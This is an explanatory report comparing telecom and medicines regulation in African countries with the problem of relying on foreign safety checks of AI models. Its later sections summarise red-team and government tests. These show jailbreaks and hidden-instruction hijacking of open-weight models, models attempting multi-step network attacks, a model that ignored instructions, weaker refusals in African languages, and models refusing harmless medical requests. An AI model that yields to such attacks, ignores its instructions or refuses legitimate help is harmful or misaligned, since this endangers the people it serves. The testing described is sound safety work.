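Phone records did not bring a rescue for Gbolahan Olaniyi, a farm manager held captive for about six weeks in late 2025. One of the kidnappers had handed him a phone and told him to buy data for two of the gang's numbers. He escaped when the guards left their post. TechCabal's *When every call leaves a trail* gives researchers' and lawyers' explanations for such failures. Kidnappers often call from the victim's own phone or use SIMs registered to someone else, and many travel several kilometres before calling. A rural mast with a range of 20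 kilometres covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, so searchers who know which mast carried a call still have a large area of forest to search.

Ali Pantami, the minister who had enforced the linkage, blamed the security agencies for not using the data and said he knew of three operations in which it had worked. SaharaReporters' *Nigerian Government Admits Difficulty In Tracking SIMs Used By Kidnappers Despite NIN* (2025) reported that his successor, Bosun Tijani, blamed technical difficulties in tracking the SIMs. Both may be right, and more registration would solve neither problem.

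Other evidence is thin and mostly points the same way. The European Commission asked EU members for proof of benefits in 2012 and concluded that there were none for criminal investigations. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents phone companies, which pay for much of registration, so it has a motive to be sceptical, but governments with the opposite motive haven't produced a good study either. Ghana's communications minister, however, reported a noticeable drop in SIM fraud in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric SIM registration curbs crime in Ghana, not as effective in Nigeria*. An effect on fraud is more plausible than one on kidnapping, because fraudsters often need a working number of their own.

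South Africa didn't even get all its SIMs registered. For more than a decade, informal shops sold unregistered ones for a few rand, according to Bizcommunity's *From policy to practice*. GSMA's 2016 paper had explained that registration is reliable only if the seller can check the buyer's details against a national register that includes everyone, which many of the countries that adopted the rule didn't have.

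### What made regulators effective

The copied telecoms institutions failed in different ways. Argentina's regulator could not disagree with the government. Nigerian officials enforced the country's SIM rule on more than 150 million cards, but the country lacked detectives able to use the records and, for the rule's first years, a data protection authority backed by a proper law. The 96 per cent compliance rate measured only the part of the work that phone companies could do on the state's behalf.

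The best clue to what success required is a comparison by Galal and colleagues, summarised by Wallsten, of how several countries dealt with three problems before and after regulatory reform. The government had to commit to not changing the rules once companies had invested. The regulator had to find out what the company knew about its own business, and it had to set workable prices. Chile solved all three problems and improved most, while the Philippines solved none and did worst. Countries that solved some had mixed success. This is only a handful of cases, but it fits the statistical work in one respect: a regulator made most difference when it had a particular job to do, such as restraining a private monopoly.

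Competition also helped, and Wallsten's estimates suggest it did so with or without a regulator. Rival companies also have a strong incentive to complain when the dominant one cheats, and their complaints can give a small regulator information that its own staff could not collect.

Even weak telecom regulators had one advantage over a future AI regulator. A phone company needs masts, shops and radio frequencies in the country, and it can't legally operate without a licence, so the regulator can always withdraw its licence or frequencies. The provider of a hosted AI model needs none of these. A clinic that uses the model does have premises and a registration, so a small state can hold the clinic to a rule much more easily than it can the provider.

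## Can a country rely on another country's checks? The case of medicines

In 2012 Uganda's register of approved medicines listed 3,130 products, of which 2,992 came from abroad, mostly from India. Ugandan inspectors used to visit every factory applying to sell there, even those in Germany or Belgium, which have their own inspectors. According to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*, guidelines from 2016 let them read documents instead when a factory is in a country with a well-established regulator. This spared them visits for at most about a fifth of the products.

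Uganda's shortcut is a form of reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in making its own decision. Medicines regulators have developed reliance much further than telecom regulators, with shared reports, deadlines and joint inspections. But dozens of children died in The Gambia in 2022 after importers and officials trusted a foreign certificate without checking what supported it.

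### Which regulators can check a medicine

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified. A substandard medicine is authorised but fails its quality standard, while a falsified one deliberately misrepresents what it is or who made it. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* (Vandy, Samai and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly cost at about $30.5 billion. The one-in-ten estimate is an average over many countries and kinds of product, so the risk in a particular pharmacy may be far higher or lower.

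WHO grades national regulators on a scale of four maturity levels:

- Level 1: the country has no formal approach to regulation.
- Level 2: the regulator reacts to problems and has some parts of a system.
- Level 3: the regulator has a stable, formal system and performs most core functions effectively.
- Level 4: the regulator keeps improving and matches the best international practice.

The grade depends on nine functions, such as approving medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples and collecting reports of side effects. WHO breaks these down into more than 268 indicators.

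In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to a WHO announcement on WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. The others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. No African regulator has reached level 4, as those of Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Singapore have. In October 2025 nearly 84 per cent of African regulators were below level 3, according to *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa*, and Mozambique's promotion lowers that only to about 82 per cent. A grade may also cover only some products, as with South Africa's level 3 for vaccines.

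Medicines regulation in Africa has improved since 2010, when WHO found that 63 per cent of 46 sub-Saharan countries had minimal regulatory capacity and 7 per cent had moderately developed systems. That assessment predates the present scale, so the improvement can't be measured exactly in levels.

Nearly every African country has a medicines regulator on paper. Vandy and colleagues cite a 2020 World Bank study that found that Angola had never registered a medicine, because the government had not yet given its approval, and that registration in Libya was inactive. These are good examples of isomorphic mimicry. WHO's grading partly guards against it, provided that outsiders do the grading. By 2024 WHO's experts had assessed 18 African regulators, while 33 had graded themselves, and regulators rarely publish their self-assessments.

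### Prequalification and the 90-day promise

A weak regulator can rely on WHO's checks. Under WHO's prequalification programme, a manufacturer submits a file on its medicine, a WHO team evaluates the evidence, and inspectors visit the factory. Manufacturers want prequalification because it lets them bid in international tenders.

In a 2008 survey of antimalarial medicines, 3 of 83 prequalified samples (3.6 per cent) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 others (60.4 per cent). *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites this as support for the prequalification programme. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but part of it probably arises because companies that expect to fail an inspection have little reason to apply. This hardly matters to a buyer, because the label identifies better medicines either way.

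Prequalification didn't at first spare countries from repeating the work. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes a typical path of three steps for products that UN agencies bought: approval by a regulator in a rich country, WHO prequalification, and then registration in each importing country. (Medicines, unlike some other products, could skip the rich country.) The collaborative registration procedure is meant to shorten the last step. It works like this:

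1. The manufacturer of a prequalified medicine chooses to take part and sends the national regulator the same file that WHO approved, with small changes for things like local labels.
2. If the regulator agrees to use the procedure, it gets access to WHO's assessment reports and inspection findings.
3. The regulator commits itself to decide within 90 days of that access. It need not assess the whole file again or inspect the factory.
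4. It then has up to 30 more days to tell WHO and the manufacturer what it decided.

The regulator can still refuse the medicine. By 2018 the procedure had produced 403 registrations, and 36 countries and a group of 15 Caribbean nations were taking part, according to a Gates Foundation graphic in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*.

### Certificates and levels of review

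For medicines that WHO has not prequalified, regulators commonly ask for a certificate of pharmaceutical product, which the exporting country's regulator issues to confirm the medicine's legal status there. How well the certificate protects patients depends on which exporting countries the importer accepts. Egypt requires proof that the product is registered and on the market in one of 24 countries it has chosen, or that WHO has prequalified it. This keeps out medicines that companies make only for export and that nobody takes in countries with strict regulators.

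*Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compared six level 3 regulators and found that they use up to three depths of review. In a verification review, officials mainly confirm that the product is the one a trusted body has approved. An abridged review re-examines parts of the evidence, and a full review covers all of it. Even for the lightest review of a biological product, Egypt requires the company to submit the foreign agency's complete, unredacted assessment report, the questions that agency asked, the answers it received, and a "sameness letter" about the product.

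Regulators also need to know which other regulators to trust. WHO is replacing the term "stringent" regulators with a list of authorities that it has evaluated. By August 2025 the list involved 39 agencies, according to WHO (2025). However, WHO (2026) states on its interim list for medical devices that the regulator or buyer using the list decides whether to rely on a listed authority and remains responsible for that decision.

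### ZAZIBONA

Countries can also share the work of reviewing medicines. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began joint reviews under a scheme called ZAZIBONA, after the first two letters of each country's name. All four had long backlogs, high staff turnover and too little money. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme works.

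A company sends the same file to at least two member countries and pays each the usual fee. A coordinator assigns one country to write the first review and another to write a second, and WHO checks the quality of both reports. Reviewers from all the countries then discuss the medicine at a meeting held every three months, which the countries take turns hosting and paying for. The group recommends approval or rejection, and each country makes its own decision.

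If a company applies to n countries and each reviews the medicine alone, the countries do n reviews in total, whereas under ZAZIBONA they do two. Two countries would save no reviews, though each would get a second opinion. Nine countries, the number of active members a few years ago, would save seven reviews.

The scheme rejects some of the medicines it reviews. Of the 203 products it had finished with by October 2019, it recommended 56 per cent and rejected 20 per cent, and the companies withdrew the other 24 per cent.

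Governments joined readily because they kept their fees and the final say. This arrangement has caused delays, since some national offices sent the group's questions to manufacturers late or not at all. To be an active member, a country needs a law on registering medicines and staff who can assess files or inspect factories. Other countries attend as observers, so those that need the most help can do the least of the work and presumably learn more slowly.

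### Did approval get faster?

Zimbabwe has the best figures over time. The figures in the table come from *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*, except South Africa's, which is based on *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency*.

| Country and product | Period | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, medicines generally | 2003–2015 | Medians between 516 and 1,673 days |
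| Zimbabwe, Truvada (an HIV pill) | 2009 | 1,045 days |
| Zimbabwe, new medicines | 2019 | Median of 473 days |
| Zimbabwe, a vaginal ring that prevents HIV | 2021 | 133 days |
| Zimbabwe, an injection that prevents HIV | 2022 | 159 days |
| South Africa, new medicines | 2015–2018 | Median a little under 1,650 days |

Zimbabwe used an abridged review for the ring and the injection because at least one regulator it trusts had already approved each of them. Reliance probably explains much of the speed, but not all of it. Zimbabwe's review times had already been falling, and officials had strong reason to prioritize two new products against a major epidemic.

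ZAZIBONA's median time to a recommendation was 5 months in 2014, 9 months in each year from 2015 to 2017, 18 months in 2018 and 9 months in 2019. Over the longer period to December 2021 it was 12 months, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, and some members took much longer when they reviewed medicines on their own. These times exclude the months before the joint review starts and the months a country takes to decide afterwards, so patients wait longer than these figures.

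None of these figures measures safety, since a regulator could halve its approval time by reviewing applications less carefully. There is less evidence that borrowed checks keep out bad medicines, and it consists mainly of the 2008 malaria survey and ZAZIBONA's rejections.

### What the importing country still has to do

An assessment made abroad describes a medicine as its maker presented it to the assessor. The importing country still has to check that the boxes arriving at its ports contain that product, from that factory. It also has to license and inspect importers and pharmacies, because a medicine that left the factory in good condition can later be replaced by a fake or spoil in a hot storeroom.

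Regulators also have to collect reports of harm, a task known as pharmacovigilance, because the trials before approval may not have included people like the patients who later take the medicine, or people taking the same other drugs alongside it. When something goes wrong, the importing country needs to know who sold the product and have the power to recall it. Vandy and colleagues find that regulators at levels 1 and 2, the weakest, do worst at monitoring medicines after they go on sale and at enforcing the rules. Relying on another country's regulator can't replace either task.

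### The cough syrups in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's medicines from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, in the Indian state of Haryana, reached The Gambia. Four of the syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals found in antifreeze. Manufacturers sometimes use diethylene glycol, which destroys the kidneys, in place of a safer solvent because it's cheaper. The Gambian government later counted 70 child deaths.

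Diethylene glycol was a well-known danger long before the outbreak in The Gambia. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937, and at least 15 major outbreaks have followed around the world, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the Gambian outbreak as the first reported diethylene glycol outbreak from imported medicines.

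At least five checks should have been in place between the factory and the children. The details come from health minister Ahmadou Samateh's (2023) statement on the official inquiry and from the Indian news site The Wire, which obtained the inquiry's report.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Indian regulator's certificate of good manufacturing practice | Maiden had one, although the Indian states of Gujarat and Kerala had publicly reported substandard products from the company |
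| The importer's own checks | Atlantic Pharmaceuticals visited the site once, relied on the certificate and did not look up Maiden's record |
| The importer's supervising pharmacist | He approved the import without a background check, and he also worked for the Gambian regulator |
| Registration with the Gambian regulator | The law required it, but officials only "listed" the syrups, which meant recording basic details in case of a recall |
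| A national laboratory | The law had provided for one years earlier, but the health ministry never set it up |

No Gambian official read anyone's assessment of the syrups, so this was not reliance in WHO's sense. People treated a certificate about a factory as a judgement on a product. Registration would have required someone to ask for evidence about each syrup, and might have turned up the warnings from Gujarat and Kerala. It might still have missed the poison, because the paperwork can be in order even when a cheap solvent goes into the next batch. A chemical test of the shipment is the check most likely to catch that.

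A country without a laboratory can buy that test elsewhere, as The Gambia did once children were dying. A small regulator doesn't need to test every medicine and could reasonably begin with children's syrups, where this poison has usually been found for decades.

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2022), announced in October that none of the four syrups had been registered there. They weren't registered in The Gambia either. Both countries required registration, but the Gambian regulator had a way around its own rule. Nobody seems to have tried to sell the syrups in South Africa, so the comparison doesn't prove that its regulator would have stopped them. But a company that tried would have had to answer much harder questions than what its product was called.

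### How doctors found it

On 26 July a children's kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital told the health ministry that an unusual number of small children had stopped passing urine. The country kept no routine figures on kidney injury, so officials had nothing to compare her numbers with. By 12 August they knew of 37 cases, and 30 of those children had died.

Infection was plausible, as there had been floods and some children elsewhere in the country had tested positive for *E. coli*. But doctors noticed that some children got worse after taking certain medicines. WHO helped send samples to laboratories in Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland. On 7 September, 78 days after the shipment arrived, the ministry advised the public to stop using paracetamol syrup. It did not wait for the results, and some people complained that it had no conclusive evidence. A ban on promethazine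 syrup, one of the four poisoned products, followed within days.

The laboratories found the chemicals in 4 of 23 medicines. On 4 October the ministry stopped imports from Maiden, and WHO warned the rest of the world the next day. Health workers and the Red Cross then went from house to house to collect the bottles. The outbreak was under control by November.

The evidence linking the syrups to the deaths is strong. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports that investigators from WHO and the ministry compared 63 sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same villages. About 59 per cent of the sick children had taken a suspect syrup, against 6 per cent of the healthy ones. The remaining sick children are only weak evidence against the link, because many parents couldn't remember which medicines they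 had given.

Everything that worked here depended on local people. A specialist recognised a pattern, and the regulator's import records let investigators trace the bottles to one shipment. Even the minimal "listing" helped somewhat with the recall, as intended.

### What The Gambia and India changed

The Gambian government dismissed the regulator's director and ended his deputy's contract. It permanently revoked the importer's licence and promised a proper department to handle reports of harm. The World Bank helped pay for a laboratory, which President Adama Barrow opened in June 2026, almost exactly four years after the shipment landed (allAfrica, *Aki Outbreak Exposes Serious Weaknesses in Country's Health System*, 2026). The High Court had still not ruled on the families' case by the end of July 2026, when the judge was waiting for final written arguments (The Point, *Court sets date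 for final brief adoption in AKI case*, 2026).

India's government never accepted that the syrups killed the children. It appointed a committee that cleared Maiden, and it did not publish the committee's report. The health minister argued that only 4 of 23 samples had failed, but the samples were of different medicines, not from one batch. The company has always denied wrongdoing.

Since June 2023, India has required exporters of cough syrup to get a test certificate from a government laboratory before they ship it. Testing before export makes sense because one laboratory near the factory protects every importing country, including those without a laboratory. But the safety of Gambian children still depends on how well Indian officials do their jobs, and importing countries have little say over Indian law or its enforcement. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026)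 investigated three Indian syrup makers and found a pattern of legal loopholes, regulatory failures and delays in holding anyone to account.

### How Tanzania and Ghana built regulators

Tanzania's regulator reached level 3 for medicines in 2018 and Ghana's in 2020. They were the first two in Africa to do so, according to *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*. Both reached level 3 for vaccines in 2025.

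Neither regulator is large. Tanzania has 1.76 regulatory staff per million people, or about 120 for a population of nearly 70 million. That is the lowest ratio among the six regulators that Owusu-Asante and colleagues compared, while Egypt has 30 per million. Tanzania manages partly by bringing in outside experts, who join its own reviewers every two months to work through the waiting applications. New applications wait two to eight weeks before a review begins, compared with two to six months in Ghana, which uses only its own staff, and about a year in South Africa.

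Medicine companies provide most of the regulators' money. The government pays 12 per cent of the regulator's budget in Tanzania and 22 per cent in Ghana, and application fees supply nearly all the rest. Zimbabwe's regulator is funded entirely by fees. A regulator with its own income can hire reviewers without waiting for the finance ministry, and its income grows with the market. But it depends on fees from the companies it judges, and it earns nothing from looking for fakes in village shops. Fees therefore suit the approval of new medicines better than the checking of medicines already on sale, which The Gambia lacked.

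Owusu-Asante and colleagues include officials from the regulators they studied, and these officials filled in most of the questionnaires. Even so, they judged their own staffing too small for everything the law requires. Level 3 doesn't guarantee that the medicines in a country's pharmacies are safe. Vandy and colleagues expect a moderate risk of bad medicines at this level, though they base this on judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

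The successful regulators seem to have laboratory work in common. Vandy and colleagues rate quality testing as operational in Tanzania, Ghana, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, and partial in Rwanda. Ethiopia's analysts also test samples routinely, according to *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future* (2026), a World Bank feature carried by allAfrica.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union adopted a treaty in 2019 to create an African Medicines Agency, which would coordinate regulators across the continent. The agency began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025 and set up its seven technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By then, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to the allAfrica editorial *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify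 the Ama Treaty* (2026).

The day after the committees started, the agency opened two offices that it calls hubs. One will look for gaps in regulators' skills and coordinate training, and the other will help African manufacturers understand what regulators require, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026).

The agency won't replace national regulators, as its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, who used to run Ghana's, makes clear in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026). Her article is mainly about what it costs manufacturers to go through a separate process in every country. A shared assessment should lower that cost and may bring medicines to patients sooner, but it could have helped the children in The Gambia only if someone at the port had insisted on seeing it.

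Seven years passed between the treaty and the first committee meetings, which is slow but may be wise. An agency that had tried to approve medicines for 55 countries in its first year would have risked taking on more than it could handle. It's too early to know whether the agency has improved anything.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models share only some of the properties that let a health ministry rely on WHO's assessment of a malaria tablet, so a ministry with few engineers may not be able to rely on foreign tests of an AI model in the same way.

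A drug company has to tell the regulator if it changes a tablet's recipe, so a trial from 2009 still describes the tablet patients take today. But an AI provider may update a model, or a deployer may fine-tune it, before anyone has published a careful trial of the earlier version. An Egyptian official who required a sameness letter for a chatbot would need a new one every few weeks.

AI models are easier to check than medicines in one respect. Batches of syrup always differ slightly, and a laboratory has to use up some of each to test it. Copies of an open-weight model are identical, and a technician can confirm in minutes that the file on a clinic's computer matches the one a foreign laboratory tested. That makes it easy to rule out the equivalent of a contaminated batch, as long as nobody has altered the model on purpose.

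There are also agreed methods for testing medicines. Researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, and compare how many recover. A chemist can measure how much diethylene glycol is in a syrup, and a chemist in another country will get nearly the same number. Researchers have begun to run trials of AI in clinics too, but there is no standard way to measure whether a chatbot's advice is safe, and two panels of nurses might mark the same answers differently.

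Most of a drug trial's result applies in other countries because patients' bodies differ less between countries than their languages do. Paracetamol brings down a fever in Banjul much as it does in Geneva, but a test of a chatbot in English is weaker evidence about its answers in Mandinka. Some drugs do act differently in different populations, though, and some information a chatbot might give, such as a dosing table, is the same in any language.

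Finally, a regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions and doses, whereas people use one general-purpose model to draft letters, write software and answer questions about a sick baby. Nobody can test all of those uses in advance. An assessment of such a model is more like the certificate Maiden's factory held than like the approval of a medicine, because it shows something about how the maker works but little about the particular product a patient receives. The comparison with medicines works better for a narrow tool, such as a chatbot that only advises on doses, runs on a fixed version and answers in a language somebody has tested.

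Harm from AI may also be harder to notice. The Gambian specialist saw many children with the same rare symptom within a few weeks, and the bottles in their homes came from a single dated shipment. A chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous answers would kill one child through a wrong dose and another through a missed case of meningitis, in different clinics and different months, and each would look like an ordinary death.

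## What safety comes inside an imported model?

A clinic that starts using a foreign AI model also gets some of the maker's safety work, even if the health ministry does nothing. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety travels with the technology if countries agree on how to test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026), who serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, replies in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. A developer who downloads a model's weights also misses much of the safety work, because it happens on the maker's servers and among its staff.

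### The layers of protection

If someone asks the rural clinic's chatbot for help poisoning a relative, the model may decline because its maker trained it to. This is called a trained refusal. If the model is hosted, the provider usually also runs filters, which are separate programs that check each message before the model answers it and each reply before the user sees it. The provider can also monitor the clinic's account and close it if such requests, which break the usage terms, keep coming. When the provider learns of a new kind of misuse, it can change the filters or the model for every customer at once.

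The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, separates model-level safeguards from system-level ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights. System-level safeguards, such as filters, run outside the model and aren't included in a download. The table assumes that a deployer who chooses an open-weight model runs the model on its own computers. A hosting company might add back some of the missing safeguards.

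| Safety layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model, unchanged | Open-weight model, fine-tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, but whoever runs the model can remove them | Possibly weaker |
| Filters on messages and replies | Yes, on the provider's servers | Only if the deployer adds them | Only if the deployer adds them |
| Usage terms | Yes, and the provider can close an account | A licence that the maker can hardly enforce | The same licence |
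| Account monitoring | Yes | No | No |
| Incident response | The provider can block or repair the model for everyone | Each deployer acts alone | Each deployer acts alone |
| Updates | Automatic, sometimes unwelcome | Only if the deployer installs the new version | Only if the deployer installs it and repeats the fine-tuning |
| Published test results | Apply until the version changes | Apply to the model without the maker's filters | No longer fully apply |

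Users can alter an open-weight model to strip out its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the developer only wanted to improve its grasp of a local language.

Usage terms also lose most of their effect. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comes with the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The maker of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, wrote a custom licence for it, TechInformed reports. But a company has little chance of enforcing its conditions if it can't see who is running its model.

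Losing one layer can matter a great deal because layers multiply. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and f the share of the remainder that the filters catch. The share that gets through is

(1 − r)(1 − f)

In an invented example where a model and its filters each stop 90 per cent of harmful requests, 10 requests in 1,000 succeed, compared with 100 without the filters. This calculation probably understates how many succeed with filters, because a request that fools the model may fool the filters as well.

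These safeguards deal mainly with harmful requests. Refusing a mother who asks for the right dose of a medicine would not help her, and a filter that looks for dangerous topics would probably let a wrong answer through. She depends instead on testing, updates and someone responding when an answer turns out to be wrong. With a downloaded model, the updates and the response depend on the clinic.

### Government tests of open-weight models

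Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so CAISI tested it as a developer elsewhere would receive it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten longer tasks, which asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without saying why. Ten is a small sample, but a model that refused half of such tasks would have only about a one in a thousand chance of refusing none of the ten. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious.

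In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. It did better against CAISI's attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks worked, and it resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the hosted American models. Z.ai had published no test results on safeguards, so GLM-5.2's entry in the last row of the table comes from a foreign government's tests.

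CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. That makes it an unfair comparison of the models themselves, but it reflects what a clinic would get if it rented an American model or downloaded GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which might do better. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts and did not alter the weights. The safeguard tests covered hacking and biology, the dangers that most worry the US government, and did not check whether the model gets an infant's dose right.

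CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers switched off the American models' filters to measure ability, so the results don't show which model is safer to use.

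Z.ai appeared to take more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for safety work, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed was a first for a Chinese lab, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. The company said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai can run these system-level safeguards on its own servers but can't make anyone else use them. Critics told Reuters that the protections would be harder to enforce later.

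After GLM-5.3's release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in one set of tests and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in another.

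CAISI isn't neutral either. When it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A ministry in Dakar has good reason to read such reports with care. But the GLM-5.2 assessment found that the model resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals, a result that propaganda would be unlikely to include. Anyone with enough computers can also download the same weights and repeat the tests, which is impossible with a hosted model after its provider has changed it.

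The hacking results matter to a poorer country even if none of its clinics uses these models. A criminal abroad can use GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital in Accra, and Ghana's rules on what its hospitals may install would not prevent it.

### When the user doesn't write in English

Models, including hosted ones, tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in African languages than in English. *LSR* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older hosted model from Google, with 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90 per cent in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 in Igbo, 40 in Hausa and 35 in Igala, a smaller Nigerian language. With so few requests, only about three refusals separate Yoruba from Igala, so the ranking of the African languages is unreliable. The drop from English to the four African languages combined is too large to be due to chance.

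*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three open-weight models, Aya 101 and two sizes of Meta's Llama, refused many requests in English but none in Yoruba, even though Aya 101's training had deliberately included Yoruba. OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o Mini refused 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, as it understood all three languages well and attacks on it seldom succeeded.

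That seems inconsistent with the other result for a Google model, but the studies used different requests and different measures. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are refusal rates, while the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is about how often attacks succeeded. A model can fail to refuse a request and still give an attacker no useful help.

A refusal count can make a model look safe when it is just bad at the language, as happened in a study of Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model without safety training in Hausa appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests. But another AI model judged 96.2 per cent of the answers to be of low quality, and the answers often didn't engage with the Hausa text at all. The tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless requests.

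*TukaBench* (2026), which covers several African languages, deals with this by separating refusals from deflections, which are off-target or incoherent answers. Each harmful request then ends in one of three ways, so

refused + harmful answer + deflected = 100 per cent

A model that produces nonsense scores well if only harmful answers are counted. When the study counted harmful answers and deflections together, the languages with the least digital text had the worst results, while Swahili had the clearest refusals. The models also refused many harmless requests, often close to half, in English as well as in African languages. For a patient asking about a fever, a refusal can be as bad as a confused answer.

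If a model can't produce dangerous advice in Hausa because it can hardly write Hausa, a developer who fine-tunes it on the language may remove the only thing preventing that advice. The training would also have to include refusals in Hausa. The Hausa study attempted to do this.

Filters don't reliably fill the gap. *AfriGuard* (Azime, 2026) tested models in English and ten African languages and found that guardrail models, which are AI models designed as filters, were worse than general chatbot models at recognising harmful requests. The models also had a poor grasp of the right response, with F1 scores below 60 per cent. (An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.) So a developer who downloads an open-weight model and adds a ready-made filter may still be missing a layer of safety.

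African researchers have started to supply the missing tests. The mobile operators' association GSMA and Zindi, a data science platform, asked people across the continent to make AI models misbehave, and 320 participants sent in more than 42,000 attacks. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* keeps 4,216 that worked consistently, a third of them in Swahili and about a fifth in Hausa. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* dates the benchmark's publication to 29 July 2026. A health ministry could start with the roughly 325 tests (7.7 per cent) that cover unsafe medical advice.

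The collection contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how often a model fails. The large share in Swahili may only reflect who took part. The judges were also AI models, which often handle the languages involved badly.

Governments are less far along. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety (2025)* found no AI safety institutes in Africa, and concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured. However, Kenya belongs to an international network of ten government bodies that work on testing AI, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, and is the only African member.

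### Do tests made elsewhere carry over?

Language is one of several things that change when a model is used in a new country. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests come from Western settings and can miss dangers specific to the places where people use the system.

Safety testers imagine a way harm could happen, then check whether the model makes it possible. Companies and regulators use the results to decide whether to release the model. The test therefore depends on how well the testers understand the conditions in which the model will be used. In sub-Saharan Africa, 40 per cent of health facilities have reliable electricity, and there are 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that WHO considers necessary for universal health coverage. Power, water and hospitals also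 depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others. An AI system could pass every test, work as designed, and still contribute to a disaster because nobody had tested it in those conditions.

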